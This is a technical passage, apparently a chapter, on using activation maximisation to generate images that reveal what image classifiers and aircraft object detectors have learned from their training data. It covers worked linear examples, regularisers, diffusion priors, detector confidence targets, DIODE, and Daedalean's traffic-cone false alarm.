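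With $w = (2, 1, 0)$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, the generated input is $(2, 1, 0)$. The logo appears at half the strength of the rotor, and there is no sky. In the linear case, the generated input therefore shows the relative sizes of the weights.

The algorithm converges quickly. If it starts from $(0, 0, 0.8)$, a faint patch of sky left by the random noise, and uses a step size of 0.5, the image becomes $(1, 0.5, 0.4)$, then $(1.5, 0.75, 0.2)$, then $(1.75, 0.875, 0.1)$. The sky fades only because of the penalty. Without it, the rotor and logo would grow without limit, and the sky would stay at 0.8 because its gradient would be zero. A viewer might then think that the network responds to sky.

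Now suppose that in the dataset every helicopter photograph contains both a rotor and a logo, each at strength 1, and no other photograph contains either. Three networks with different weights could have learned to recognise helicopters from these photographs:

| Weights (rotor, logo, sky) | Score of every helicopter photograph | Score of every other photograph | Generated input |
|---|---|---|---|
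| (3, 0, 0) | 3 | 0 | (3, 0, 0) |
| (2, 1, 0) | 3 | 0 | (2, 1, 0) |
| (0, 3, 0) | 3 | 0 | (0, 3, 0) |

All three networks have identical test results and rank the photographs in the same order, so neither testing nor searching this dataset can tell them apart. The generated inputs differ because the optimiser can vary the rotor and the logo separately, while the two never vary separately in the photographs. Olah and colleagues say the main reason to generate images is that optimisation separates what causes a response from what merely occurs alongside the causes.

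In a real network $g$ is far from linear, but each step of gradient ascent uses a linear approximation to it. Simonyan and colleagues point out that close to any image the class score is approximately $w \cdot x + b$, where $w$ is the gradient at that image. Because the approximation changes as the image changes, the final picture does not display one fixed set of weights.

Yosinski and colleagues describe a case where generated images showed something that the top training images did not. One filter in the fifth layer of a network much like AlexNet responded most strongly to dog faces, and the nine training images that activated it most contained no flowers. When they ran a photograph of a cat on a flowered blanket through the network, the filter also responded to the flowers. The generated images partly show this response, though a longer list of training images might have shown it too.

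### Static that the network calls a lion

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, tested what happens when little or nothing constrains the image to look natural. They generated images for an AlexNet classifier trained on ImageNet in three ways. The first was an evolutionary algorithm that mutated individual pixels at random and kept an image whenever it beat the previous best confidence for some class. After 20,000 generations the median confidence was only about 22 per cent, but for 45 classes the algorithm had found static-like images that the network classified with at least 99 per cent confidence. The second algorithm evolved regular patterns instead of single pixels and reached a median of 88 per cent after 5,000 generations. The third method, gradient ascent, produced mostly unrecognisable images with 99.99 per cent confidence.

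Their main explanation is that a classifier learns $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of a label given an image, but not $p(x)$, the probability of encountering the image at all. It only has to place boundaries between the classes, so the region it assigns to "lion" can extend far beyond anything that looks like a photograph. An optimiser is likely to end up in that outer part of the region.

The large number of pixels makes it easier to raise the class score with barely visible changes. If a small change to each of the 786,432 numbers in a 512 × 512 colour image adds 0.0001 to the score, all the changes together add about 79.

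These images usually consist of fine, high-frequency patterns, and researchers can only partly explain why. Yosinski and colleagues measured the average activations of edge filters in the first layer and found 90 for the five that respond to the coarsest patterns, against 5.4 for the five that respond to the finest. They suggest that the next layer compensates by giving the fine filters larger weights, which also enlarge the gradient for fine patterns. Olah and colleagues think that shrinking the grids of activations from layer to layer also contributes, because it leaves a checkerboard pattern in the gradient.

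Some fooling images contain features of their class. The one for "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the one for "baseball" had red stitching on a white background. The blue might prompt a developer to check how many training photographs show starfish in water. But Nguyen and colleagues already knew the class when they noticed these features, and someone who does not know what to look for will recognise little in the images.

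Retraining on such images only partly helped. When the researchers added 9,000 of the pattern images to ImageNet as a separate class and retrained the network, its median confidence in newly evolved images fell from 88 to 12 per cent. But a network for handwritten digits was just as easy to fool after 15 rounds of retraining.

### Smoothing, shifting and fixing the frequencies

Most progress since 2013 has come from better regularisers. Simonyan and colleagues used $\lambda\lVert x\rVert^2$, the penalty from the linear example, which stops a few extreme pixels from dominating the image. Their images had recognisable parts, such as dog faces, fox ears and cup handles, but little overall structure.

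Yosinski and colleagues added three more corrections. They blurred the image every few steps and set to zero both faint pixels and pixels that contributed little to $g$. To choose the strengths, they tried 300 random combinations and looked at the results. The combination they liked best uses only blur and a very weak version of the older penalty. With it, they could almost always guess the class from a set of generated images.

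Blurring removes real edges along with the noise. Mahendran and Vedaldi had used a related penalty, total variation, which grows with the differences between neighbouring pixels and has the same problem.

Small random transformations are another way to reduce the noise. Before each step, the program randomly shifts the image by a few pixels, rotates it by a few degrees or changes its size slightly. A fine pattern that raises $g$ only when it lines up exactly with the network's filters loses its effect, whereas a rotor is still recognisable after a shift of five pixels. The optimiser maximises the average of $g(\tau(x))$ over random transformations $\tau$. Olah and colleagues shift the image by up to 16 pixels, scale it by up to 5 per cent, rotate it by up to 5 degrees and then shift it again by up to 8 pixels. They report that even small transformations are very effective.

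Olah and colleagues also had the program adjust waves instead of pixels. Any image is a sum of waves, from coarse to fine, each with a magnitude (how strong it is) and a phase (where its crests lie). Natural images have strong coarse waves and weak fine ones, so they scaled the waves to compensate for this difference. Fine patterns can still appear, but only if the gradient consistently strengthens them.

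Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) report in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* that the older method of generating these images worked for the networks of 2017 but failed for larger ones. For a vision transformer, the generated images contained far more fine detail than ImageNet photographs. Their method, MACO, represents an image as a sum of waves, fixes each wave's magnitude at its average over a set of natural images, and lets the optimiser change only the phases. They chose this approach because experiments on human vision show that people recognise objects mainly by phase. MACO needs only two random transformations, cropping and added noise, while the older method used about a dozen.

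Fel and colleagues then gave the images to six other classifiers. When the images came from FlexiViT, another vision transformer, the other classifiers recognised the intended class in 64 to 96 per cent of MACO's images, compared with 25 to 61 per cent for the older method. This is good evidence that MACO's images look more like their class, but weaker evidence that they would help to find faults, since an image that showed a peculiarity of one network would score lower.

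Making the images more realistic also lowers $g$. When the researchers left out the random crops, the class score of the generated images rose from about 5 to 8, and when they left out the added noise as well, it rose to nearly 12. Each time, the images became less realistic by both of the researchers' measures. The developer therefore has to compromise between a high score and a natural-looking image.

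This compromise makes training data harder to check, because each regulariser hides certain faults. If a network relied on fine sensor noise as a shortcut, blurring would remove that noise from the generated image. MACO would make it hard to see a shortcut like the slightly darker prints in Minsky's version of the tank story, because it fixes the magnitude of an image's coarsest component, its average brightness. Fel and colleagues themselves say that an image may have to depart from the spectrum of natural images to reveal a spurious feature. *I know it when I see it* (2017) argues more generally that regularisation is already an interpretation, made before anyone looks at the image.

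### Dumbbells with arms

The best-known discovery about training data made with this method appeared in *Inceptionism*, a June 2015 post on Google's research blog. Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) generated images for several classes of a network that Google had built. They started from noise and required only that the image have statistics similar to those of natural images, such as correlated neighbouring pixels. The generated dumbbells had muscular arms attached.

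Mordvintsev and colleagues suggest that the network's training images may never have shown a dumbbell without an arm holding it. This is a guess, and the post reports no count of the training photographs. But the arms must have come from the network, because neither random noise nor a rule that neighbouring pixels should be similar contains any information about arms. The network learned everything it computes from its training images, so arms and dumbbells almost certainly appeared together often in them.

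A dataset search would have been less useful here. If every dumbbell photograph includes an arm, the arms don't stand out among the highest-scoring photographs, just as the morning light doesn't stand out in the tank story.

It is less clear whether the arms made the network worse. If the earlier weights $(2, 1, 0)$ stand for dumbbell, arm and background, a dumbbell on a rack scores 2 and a bare arm scores 1. A network that outputs "dumbbell" for scores above 1.5 classifies both correctly, but with a threshold of 2.5 it misses the dumbbell on the rack. The generated image is the same in both cases. The post doesn't include the network's results on photographs of dumbbells alone or arms alone, which are the cases that matter for safety.

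The same post includes a second, less famous example of how generated images can reflect training data. The engineers took a photograph of clouds and repeatedly amplified whatever a chosen layer responded to. Animals appeared in the sky because the network had been trained mostly on pictures of animals. The engineers already knew this, but a developer could use the same method to look for clues about poorly documented training data.

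### Borrowing realism from another model

Smoothness is a crude description of what photographs look like. With a better one, the generated images would be easier to read, and probability theory says what the ideal would be. Let $g$ be $\log p(y \mid x)$, the logarithm of the scaled class score, and let $R$ be $-\log p(x)$, so that unlikely images incur a large penalty. Then, if the network's probabilities are right, Bayes' theorem gives

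$$g(x) - R(x) = \log p(y \mid x) + \log p(x) = \log p(x \mid y) + \log p(y)$$

The last term does not depend on the image, so $x_0$ is the most probable image of class $y$. Nobody can write down $p(x)$ for photographs, but a second network can learn an approximation, called a learned prior, from a large collection of photographs.

One kind of learned prior is a generator, a network $G$ that turns a short list of numbers $z$ into a realistic image. The optimiser adjusts $z$ rather than the pixels to maximise $g(G(z))$, so the result is always an image that $G$ can produce. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues used a generator in this way in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (2016).

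More recent work uses diffusion models, the technology behind many image generators. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and it makes a new image by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. In classifier guidance, a classifier influences every step. *Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance* (2025) gives the rule as

$$\epsilon'(x_t, t) = \epsilon(x_t, t) - \lambda\sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\;\nabla_{x_t}\log p(y \mid x_t)$$

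Here $x_t$ is the partly noisy image at step $t$, $\epsilon$ is the diffusion model's estimate of the noise in it, and $\bar{\alpha}_t$ measures how much of the clean image is left at that step. The last factor is the same gradient as in ordinary activation maximisation. Subtracting it from the noise estimate moves the image towards class $y$ when the model removes the noise. $\lambda$ sets how strongly the classifier influences the image. According to the textbook *Generative Models* (2026), guidance makes the images more realistic but noticeably less varied.

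Classifier guidance usually needs a classifier trained on noisy images, which makes it inconvenient for checking an existing network. An aircraft detector, for example, has learned from clean images. If the developer trained a special version on noisy ones, the generated images would show what that version had learned, not what the network used in flight had learned. In *Feature Space Analysis by Guided Diffusion Model*, Shirahama, Yamashita and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem by estimating at each step what the clean image will look like and feeding the estimate to the network under study. Neither the diffusion model nor the network needs further training. They look for an image whose internal activations match a set chosen in advance, rather than one that maximises a score. They applied the method to a ResNet-50 and to the image encoder of CLIP, a model that relates pictures to text.

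In *DEXTER* (2025), the optimiser changes a text prompt rather than pixels or noise. Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, turns the prompt into an image for the classifier, and the optimiser looks for the prompt that produces the highest activation. For a class, the method maximises the scaled score, against the advice of Simonyan and colleagues. This may be reasonable, since Olah and colleagues note that the scaled score works well when a generative model provides very strong regularisation. The prompt also gives the developer a description in words. However, the method can only find features that Stable Diffusion can generate from a description, which probably rules out something like a difference in film processing.

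*Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) applies the method to diffusion models themselves, to visualise their internal features. It optimises the compressed representation in which these models work, using regularisers adapted to it. The optimisation starts from an image produced by strengthening the feature being visualised, rather than from noise.

### What a strong prior adds

A learned prior makes it hard to tell whether the content of an image came from the network or from the prior. In the example of the three networks with the logo, suppose the prior comes from photographs in which rotors and logos always appear together, so that it only allows images with equal amounts $a$ of each. A network with weights $(2, 1, 0)$ gives such an image the score $2a + a = 3a$, and the penalty is $0.5\,(a^2 + a^2) = a^2$. The maximum of $3a - a^2$ is at $a = 1.5$, so the generated input is $(1.5, 1.5,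 0)$. The networks with weights $(3, 0, 0)$ and $(0, 3, 0)$ also give the score $3a$, so they produce the same image. A developer would therefore see a logo in the image for the network with weights $(3, 0, 0)$, even though that network ignores logos.

Using a prior brings back the risk of misleading correlations, which optimisation was supposed to remove. Olah and colleagues describe regularisers as a spectrum from unconstrained optimisation to dataset examples. Towards the dataset end, the images become more realistic but this risk grows. Fel and colleagues go further and say that with a learned prior, the network's contribution cannot be separated from the generative model's.

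That seems too strong as a general claim. If a developer runs two networks with the same prior, starting noise and settings, any difference between the two images must come from the networks. The example shows only that finding no difference proves little. The prior also matters less if it was learned from photographs unrelated to the project. A prior learned from the detector's own training set repeats the correlations that the developer wants to check, whereas a broad collection at least includes helicopters without the manufacturer's logo.

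The dumbbell images with arms attached would have been much weaker evidence if a diffusion model had generated them. Such a model has probably seen many photographs of people lifting weights, so it might add an arm even if the network being tested had not learned to associate arms with dumbbells. The simple prior used in 2015 produced an ugly picture, but it could not have added the arm itself. For a claim about training data, that matters more than realism. A sensible order is to use a learned prior first to get a readable suggestion, then a weak one to check whether the same feature still appears.

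Another way to get readable images is to generate them from a network trained to resist small adversarial changes. Such networks produce fewer noise patterns, so they need less regularisation. Neuhaus and colleagues used this approach with a robust ResNet50. But robust training also changes what a network learns, and their robust network was much less accurate than the ordinary networks, so it may not share their faults.

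### Why the optimum is not unique

The linear example has exactly one maximum, and the algorithm finds it from any starting point. For a real network, *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) notes that the problem is in general non-convex. The function $g - R$ can have many peaks, and the starting point determines which one gradient ascent climbs.

A small change to the linear example is enough to show this. Suppose the network recognises a helicopter by its rotor or by its logo, whichever gives the stronger signal:

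$$g(x) = \max(2x_{\text{rotor}},\ x_{\text{logo}})$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$ there are two peaks. The higher one has a rotor strength of 2 and no logo, so $g - R = 4 - 2 = 2$. The lower one has a logo strength of 1 and no rotor, so $g - R = 1 - 0.5 = 0.5$. The algorithm ends at the lower peak if the starting noise resembles a logo more than twice as much as it resembles a rotor, and otherwise it generally ends at the higher one.

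The formula in CoDANN II specifies the highest peak in the network's response, where the image shows a normal rotor. The fault is at the lower peak, where a logo alone raises the helicopter score. A better optimiser, one that always found the highest peak, would therefore never reveal this fault. A developer checking training data wants to see as many peaks as possible.

Different settings also produce different images from the same starting point. For the class "gorilla", Yosinski and colleagues show images from four combinations of regularisers, some with fine detail, some with only coarse shapes and some with sparse outlines. They think that viewing all four together often gives a better idea of the class than viewing any one. Cima and colleagues regard this freedom to choose settings as a weakness, partly because people tend to publish the images that are easiest to interpret.

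Running the algorithm from several random starts is the simplest way to find more peaks. Yosinski and colleagues published nine such images for each unit and treat the variation among them as information about the unit. The starting image makes a large difference to the result, as the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) uses this by starting from different kinds of dataset images that activate the same unit, so that each run may end at a different facet of what the unit responds to. Olah and colleagues judge that this had limited success.

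Their own solution is to generate several images at once and reward them for being different. From the activations that each image $a$ produces in a layer, they compute a table $G_a$ of how strongly each pair of filters responds in the same places, which summarises the textures in the image. They then add to the objective the term

$$C = -\sum_{a}\sum_{b \neq a} \cos(G_a, G_b)$$

where the cosine is 1 for two identical tables and lower for different ones. In one case, a single generated image seemed to show that a unit responded to the tops of dogs' heads, with eyes and downward curves. The varied images included some without eyes and one with upward curves, so the common element was fur. Dataset images agreed, and among them was a spoon with a colour and texture similar to dog fur. Another unit turned out to respond to cats, foxes and cars.

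The reward for difference can introduce objects that have nothing to do with the unit, and eyes are a common example. A developer who saw a logo in only one of several varied images would have to consider whether it came from the network or the reward.

Random starts avoid this problem, but a developer may need many of them. If 5 per cent of starting points lead to the peak with the logo, the probability that nine runs all miss it is $0.95^9$, or 63 per cent, and it takes 59 runs to bring that probability below 5 per cent. Nobody knows the percentage of such starting points beforehand. It also depends on the regulariser, which may remove the peak altogether, in which case no number of runs would find the logo.

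## Maximising a detector's confidence at a location, for a class, or for any object

Choosing what to maximise is fairly simple for a classifier, which outputs one score per class, but an object detector scores thousands of boxes at once, so the developer has to decide which scores to use. Cima and colleagues recommend maximising three kinds of confidence for their aircraft detector: confidence at a given location, confidence for a given class, and confidence that there is an object anywhere in the image.

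### Thousands of candidate boxes

Their detector is part of a system that reports other aircraft to a pilot or an autonomous flight computer, including those without equipment to broadcast their position. A camera takes images of 4,290 × 2,800 pixels. Conventional software cuts each image into at least 54 tiles of 512 × 512 pixels, which the network processes. Other conventional software then links the detections from successive images into tracks.

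CoDANN II gives few details of the network, but YOLO, a widely used family of detectors, shows how such a network can work. The version in *You Only Look Once* (2015) divides the image into a 7 × 7 grid of cells and predicts two boxes per cell, 98 in total. Later versions use three grids, for objects of different sizes, with three boxes per cell. For a 416 × 416 pixel image, the grids have 52 × 52, 26 × 26 and 13 × 13 cells, giving 10,647 boxes.

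Each box $i$ comes with four coordinates, an object score $o_i$ and a class score $c_{i,k}$ for every class $k$. For a YOLO network with 80 classes, *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020) counts 85 numbers per box, so 10,647 boxes make about 905,000 numbers. The object score estimates whether the box contains an object of any kind. The class score is conditional, meaning that it estimates the probability of class $k$ if there is an object in the box. The detector multiplies the two to get the confidence for class $k$ in box $i$:

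$$s_{i,k}(x) = o_i(x)\,c_{i,k}(x)$$

Post-processing discards every box whose confidence is below a threshold, but several boxes often remain for one object. *YOLO* (2022), which plots the candidate boxes for several images, found that usually one or two grid positions had high confidence for an object, and never more than four. The boxes from these positions nearly coincide, so a step called non-maximum suppression keeps only the one with the highest confidence.

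### The targets as formulas

With this notation, the recommended targets become short formulas. The second row of the table combines a location with a class.

| Target | $g(x)$ | What a developer can check |
|---|---|---|
| An object in box $i$ | $o_i(x)$ | Whether the response depends on position in the frame |
| Class $k$ in box $i$ | $o_i(x)\,c_{i,k}(x)$ | The same, for one class |
| Class $k$ anywhere | $\max_i\, o_i(x)\,c_{i,k}(x)$ | Whether the response depends on the right parts of the object |
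| Any object anywhere | $\max_i\, o_i(x)$ | Whether the response depends on an aircraft at all |

A developer who maximises only the class score $c_{i,k}$ may well end up studying an image in which the detector reports nothing. Suppose the detector reports boxes whose confidence, the object score times the class score, is above 0.5. A box with an object score of 0.9 and a helicopter score of 0.8 has a confidence of 0.72, so the detector reports a helicopter. A box with an object score of 0.05 and a helicopter score of 0.99 has a confidence of about 0.05, so the detector reports nothing, even though the helicopter score is higher.

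Maximising the product avoids this problem. Its gradient is

$$\frac{\partial g}{\partial x} = c_{i,k}\,\frac{\partial o_i}{\partial x} + o_i\,\frac{\partial c_{i,k}}{\partial x}$$

For the box with an object score of 0.05 and a class score of 0.99, the gradient of the object score has a weight of 0.99 and the gradient of the class score has a weight of 0.05. The optimiser therefore mainly increases the low object score.

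Not every detector has separate object and class scores. According to Cima and colleagues, aircraft detectors of this type usually output one probability per class for each box, plus one for "no object", and these add up to 1. If $p_{i,0}$ is the probability of "no object", the object score is $1 - p_{i,0}$, which is at least as high as the probability of any class. For example, if the helicopter probability is 0.99, the object score is at least 0.99.

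Maximising different targets can still produce different images in this design. One example output in CoDANN II assigns probabilities of 0.45 to fixed-wing aircraft, 0.45 to rotorcraft and 0.1 to "no object". The object score is 0.9, although neither class exceeds 0.45. An image that maximises the object score might therefore mix features of several aircraft types.

A high confidence on a generated image is also a poor measure of how probable an aircraft is. Cima and colleagues call a network calibrated if, for example, about 30 per cent of its predictions with 70 per cent confidence are wrong, and they warn that modern networks are often not calibrated. Even a calibrated network's confidence matches its accuracy only on average over inputs from the operational space, and generated images are not drawn from that space.

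### Position, parts and presence

Other aircraft can appear almost anywhere in the camera frame, because the aircraft carrying the system may roll by up to 60 degrees and pitch by up to 30. To check whether the detector works across the frame, a developer can generate helicopters in boxes at different positions and compare the images. A convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere, so the images should differ little except near the edges. If they differ elsewhere, the training photographs may have tended to share a composition, such as aircraft in the centre.

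This check covers position within a tile. The network's input does not include the tile's position in the full frame, so that position can affect the result only through the tile's content, such as sky in upper tiles and ground in lower ones.

Including the box coordinates in the target affects how an object's parts appear in the generated image. In *Inverting and Understanding Object Detectors*, Cao and Johnson (2021) compared optimising the class output with optimising the coordinates for Mask R-CNN, a detector trained on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. When they optimised only the class output, the images showed parts of objects without a clear structure. When they optimised only the coordinates, the images showed blobs in the right places with a rough outline, such as the body and beak of a bird. Consistent with this, heatmaps showed that the class output depended on local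 features such as animal heads and fur, while the coordinates depended more on edges and corners.

A loose collection of rotor blades therefore does not prove that the detector ignores the shape of a helicopter. The shape may appear if the developer adds a term such as $-\lVert b_i(x) - b^*\rVert^2$ to the target, where $b_i$ are the coordinates of the box and $b^*$ the desired ones.

The any-object target is useful for finding things that should not trigger a detection, such as birds or the edges of clouds. The optimiser can produce whichever type of object is easiest, so many runs may show the same type. The detector may still detect drones, for example, even if none appear in the images.

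### A helicopter in the background image

CoDANN II shows two images generated for an aircraft detector, each with a fixed box marked in red. Starting from random noise, the optimiser maximised the probability of "helicopter" in the box for one image and of "background", meaning no object, for the other. The background image still contains a small shape that could pass for a helicopter. Cima and colleagues explain that other boxes also affected the optimisation.

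The formula for the target helps to explain how such a shape can survive. If the target is $p_{i,0}$ for one box $i$, removing a helicopter from a different part of the image does not increase it. Neighbouring boxes also depend on many of the same pixels, so a change that increases the target in one box can create a shape in another. The training data may contribute too, because most boxes in a photograph of a helicopter contain background, and the network could have learned that background in one box often accompanies a helicopter in another. CoDANN II does not test this.

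To generate an image in which the detector finds nothing, the developer has to include all the boxes:

$$g_{\text{empty}}(x) = \min_i\, p_{i,0}(x)$$

Suppose $p_{i,0}$ is 0.99 in the selected box and 0.1 in another box that contains a helicopter shape. The single-box target is already 0.99 and can barely increase, but $g_{\text{empty}}$ is only 0.1, so maximising it would change the helicopter shape. However, a plain grey picture may already have a high $g_{\text{empty}}$, so the result would probably reveal little about the training data.

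Other figures in CoDANN II show images generated for 32 early activations of an aircraft detector, and the 32 filters of a first layer before and after training. Noisy patterns in the trained filters can indicate too little training, but Cima and colleagues warn that clean patterns do not prove that training was sufficient.

### Objects that nobody requested

Leaving the other boxes free can also be useful. Cao and Johnson maximised the class score of a single box and ignored all other outputs. The requested object appeared along with others that often accompany it, such as broccoli near a carrot, and a bed and a couch below a dog and a cat.

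To measure this, they generated 1,000 images per category from different random starts, ran the detector on them and recorded every other object with a confidence above 0.5. People appeared near more than 20 per cent of the beds, but beds rarely appeared near people. Surfboards and boats appeared below people, and birds and umbrellas above them. Birds also tended to be on the right, which Cao and Johnson suggest may reflect how photographers composed the pictures.

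This is encouraging for checking training data, because nobody had to think of surfboards beforehand. But the counts do not measure how often objects occur together in the dataset. Surfboards appeared near most of the generated people, and it seems unlikely that most people in a collection of everyday photographs are near a surfboard. A developer can use the counts to choose which combinations to look up in the dataset. An aircraft detector has no class for helipads or hangars, so a person or a general-purpose detector would have to count them.

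Cao and Johnson also generated images for whole layouts, with several objects in specified places and nothing else. This is harder, because thresholds and non-maximum suppression block the gradient between the final list of detections and the pixels. Their method repeats these steps:

1. Run the image through the network and collect the scores and coordinates of all candidate boxes.
2. Find a small change to these numbers that would make the post-processing return the desired layout. For each desired object, this means giving the best-matching box the right class and coordinates. Any unwanted box that would survive becomes background.
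3. Move the image one gradient step towards the changed numbers.

After 1,000 rounds, the example images reproduced the desired layouts. They show clear details, such as wheels, windows and faces, so they are useful for checking object parts. However, the second step suppresses unrequested objects, and these give clues about which objects appear together in the data. Maximising a single box is better for finding such combinations.

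The generated images also depend on the design of the detector. Cao and Johnson generated images from 1,000 layouts with each detector and scored, from 0 to 100, how well each detector found the same objects in them. Images from Faster R-CNN scored 94.8 on Faster R-CNN and 86.1 on the closely related Mask R-CNN. Images from RetinaNet, which has a different design, scored 91.6 on RetinaNet but only 59.4 on Faster R-CNN. All the detectors had learned from the same photographs, so these differences cannot come from the data. An odd feature is more likely to come from the data if it appears in images from several designs.

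### DIODE: generating objects of a chosen class and position

Another method, DIODE, generates large numbers of images from a detector alone. Chawla, Yin and colleagues (2021), in *Data-free Knowledge Distillation for Object Detection*, developed it to train a new detector when the original photographs are unavailable. Instead of maximising a score, it minimises the loss that developers use to train the detector:

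$$x_0 = \operatorname*{argmin}_x\,\bigl(L_{\text{conf}} + L_{\text{box}} + L_{\text{category}} + R\bigr)$$

The three loss terms measure how far the detector's output is from the desired object scores, coordinates and classes.

1. It draws a class at random, with equal probabilities, and a box centre anywhere in the image. The width and height of the box are between 10 and 75 per cent of those of the image.
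2. It fills the image with random noise.
3. It randomly flips or shifts the image, changes its brightness or contrast, or blanks out part of it.
4. It runs the detector, computes the loss and adjusts the pixels, and then returns to step 3, for 5,000 rounds in total.

Part of DIODE's regulariser $R$ penalises rough textures and extreme pixel values, as in the methods for classifiers. The other part uses the network's batch normalisation layers, which rescale activations and store their average and variance from training. It penalises images whose activations have a different average or variance. *Dreaming to Distill* (2019) had already used this penalty for classifiers, because simpler penalties left the images far from natural ones.

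For checking data, this penalty has an advantage over a diffusion model, because the stored numbers come from the detector's own training and add nothing from other photographs. The disadvantage is that the numbers describe whole training photographs, including the objects' surroundings.

Chawla and colleagues saw such surroundings in their images, including tracks under trains and water under ships. In one run for a microwave oven, the detector also found cups and bowls with high confidence. They attribute the extra objects to the batch-normalisation penalty. That penalty cannot fully explain the surroundings in detectors generally, because Cao and Johnson saw them too when their only regularisers were blurring and penalties on pixel values. Still, a helipad in a DIODE image might come from the stored averages and have no effect on the helicopter score. A developer can run the optimisation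 again without the penalty and see whether the helipad returns.

The loss covers all the boxes, so DIODE normally removes the extra objects before it finishes. One variant keeps the ones detected with the highest confidence by adding them to the list of desired objects.

They tested the images in two ways. First, they ran a smaller detector, trained on the same photographs, on the generated images. Its mean average precision, a measure of detection accuracy with a maximum of 1, was 0.49 without the random changes in step 3 and 0.71 with all of them. Blanking out part of the image, with no other random changes, gave 0.70, perhaps because the optimiser could no longer put all the evidence in one patch.

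Then they used 120,000 images to train a new detector to imitate the original one, whose precision was 0.608 on COCO:

| Images used to train the new detector | Precision on COCO |
|---|---|
| Original COCO photographs | 0.524 |
| Photographs from ImageNet | 0.466 |
| DIODE, with extra objects kept | 0.450 |
| DIODE, one object per image | 0.418 |
| Photographs from a driving dataset | 0.313 |

The generated images were much better than real photographs of the wrong kind, so they must contain a lot of information about COCO. But the precision is an average over many classes and images, so a shortcut that affects one photograph in a hundred could be missing from the generated images without changing it much.

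Choosing positions uniformly in step 1 makes the images less like COCO. Using the real labels from COCO instead raised the precision from 0.418 to 0.462. For an audit, though, uniform positions may be better, because they place helicopters where the training photographs have none.

DIODE works only on networks with batch-normalisation layers. More recent methods use learned priors instead. *Model Inversion Attacks* (2024), a survey of ways to reconstruct private training data from a network, notes that the usefulness of such priors depends on how well they match the private data. Many photographs show aircraft large and centred, so a prior learned from them could be a poor fit for a detector of distant air traffic.

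### The traffic cone

Daedalean's detector reported a traffic cone as a helicopter, possibly because a cone resembles the triangular part under the rotor of the R66 helicopters in its training images. These targets should help to find errors of this sort. Cima and colleagues present the case as an example of what explainability methods can identify, as does Aviation Week's *Daedalean Advances First AI Applications With EASA Project*. But their picture is a screenshot from a demonstration of the detector, and CoDANN II does not describe a generated image that revealed the error.

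Maximising the helicopter confidence might not have revealed the fault. Suppose the R66 explanation is right, and the triangular part alone gives a confidence of 0.6, while a complete helicopter gives 0.95. The optimiser would keep adding parts, and the final image would show the triangle in its normal place below a rotor, giving a viewer no reason to be suspicious. The image would not show the fault, which is that the triangle alone is enough to exceed a threshold of 0.5. A developer could look for such faults by letting the optimiser change only a small patch and stopping as soon as the confidence exceeds the threshold.

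Knowing which score caused the false alarm would also help. *Explaining YOLO* (2022) produces separate heatmaps for the object score and the class score, and a developer can read the two scores separately for a photograph of a cone. If the object score is 0.9, the detector has scored the cone as an object and must then divide the class probability among the classes it was trained on, of which "helicopter" may simply be the closest. In that case, the resemblance to an R66 would explain the choice of class, but the more important gap in the training data would be a lack of cones and other ground objects labelled as background.

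In flight, the false alarm should matter little, because the system is meant to suppress its output below 300 feet above the ground. If this suppression fails, alerts about objects on the ground could distract the crew during take-off or landing. CoDANN II rates this failure as major, on a scale of minor, major, hazardous and catastrophic. The cone matters more as a sign that something may be wrong with the data.

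### Missed aircraft

A missed aircraft leaves no box to inspect, and it can be more dangerous than a false alarm. CoDANN II rates an unannounced loss of traffic alerts as catastrophic if the aircraft is autonomous and there is a threat of collision, and as hazardous if a pilot on board is also looking out. But misleading traffic information, such as a false detection, is also catastrophic on an autonomous aircraft, because it could make the aircraft pitch down close to the ground.

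The tracking software can bridge a few missed frames, but only if the misses are unrelated. If the detector missed each frame independently with a probability of 10 per cent, it would miss all of a given run of five frames only once in 100,000 cases. But gaps in the training data tend to cause related misses. If the detector misses a white helicopter against snow because no training photograph showed one, it will probably miss it in all five frames.

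Maximisation is poorly suited to finding them. Let $A$ be the set of images that show an aircraft. The worst miss is

$$x_{\text{miss}} = \operatorname*{argmin}_{x \in A}\ \max_i\, o_i(x)$$

If we drop the condition that $x$ is in $A$, the solution may be an empty sky. The optimiser cannot enforce the condition on its own, because only the network under test recognises aircraft in this procedure, and the developer wants to check how well it does so. Starting from a photograph of a helicopter does not solve the problem, because the optimiser may erase the helicopter or add a faint pattern, which no camera would record, that prevents the network from detecting it.

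The developer therefore needs another way to guarantee that the aircraft is still there. Labelled photographs provide this guarantee, but only for aircraft and conditions that somebody has photographed. A simulator can cover new ones, because it can place an aircraft in every image. The program would vary the aircraft's colour, angle, distance and background to find the combination that gives the lowest confidence. The developer would then have to confirm the result on real photographs, since a detector may respond differently to simulated images.

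A third option is to edit real photographs. Cao and Johnson replaced the texture of objects in the COCO validation photographs and left the background unchanged. The detectors' confidence fell, most sharply for large objects, but the position of the boxes changed little. A developer could recolour helicopters in photographs in the same way to look for colours in which the detector misses them.

Maximisation can still suggest which conditions to test. Cao and Johnson generated objects at five sizes, from 32 × 32 to 512 × 512 pixels. The small ones had complete outlines and typical surroundings, such as roads for cars. The largest were mostly disconnected parts and textures. Distant aircraft look small in the image, and a warning is most useful while they are still far away. If an aircraft detector behaves like the detectors for everyday objects, its response to a distant helicopter may depend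 partly on the surrounding sky, and the detector may miss the same helicopter against a forest.

Suppose that every small helicopter the developer generates is surrounded by sky. The detector's confidence might peak at 0.95 against sky and 0.7 against forest, in which case it can detect helicopters against both. Or its confidence against forest might never exceed 0.3, in which case it misses every helicopter there. The generated images could be the same in both cases, so the developer has to test the detector on pictures of distant helicopters against forest to tell which is true.

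## Checking the internal features of a runway-landing network

Internal activations are especially useful as targets when a network's output gives a developer little to inspect. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) study a network that locates the corners of a runway in a camera image so that a landing aircraft can compute its position. The network outputs coordinates without a confidence estimate. They examine its internal features to check what it has learned.

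### Why a single neuron is a poor target

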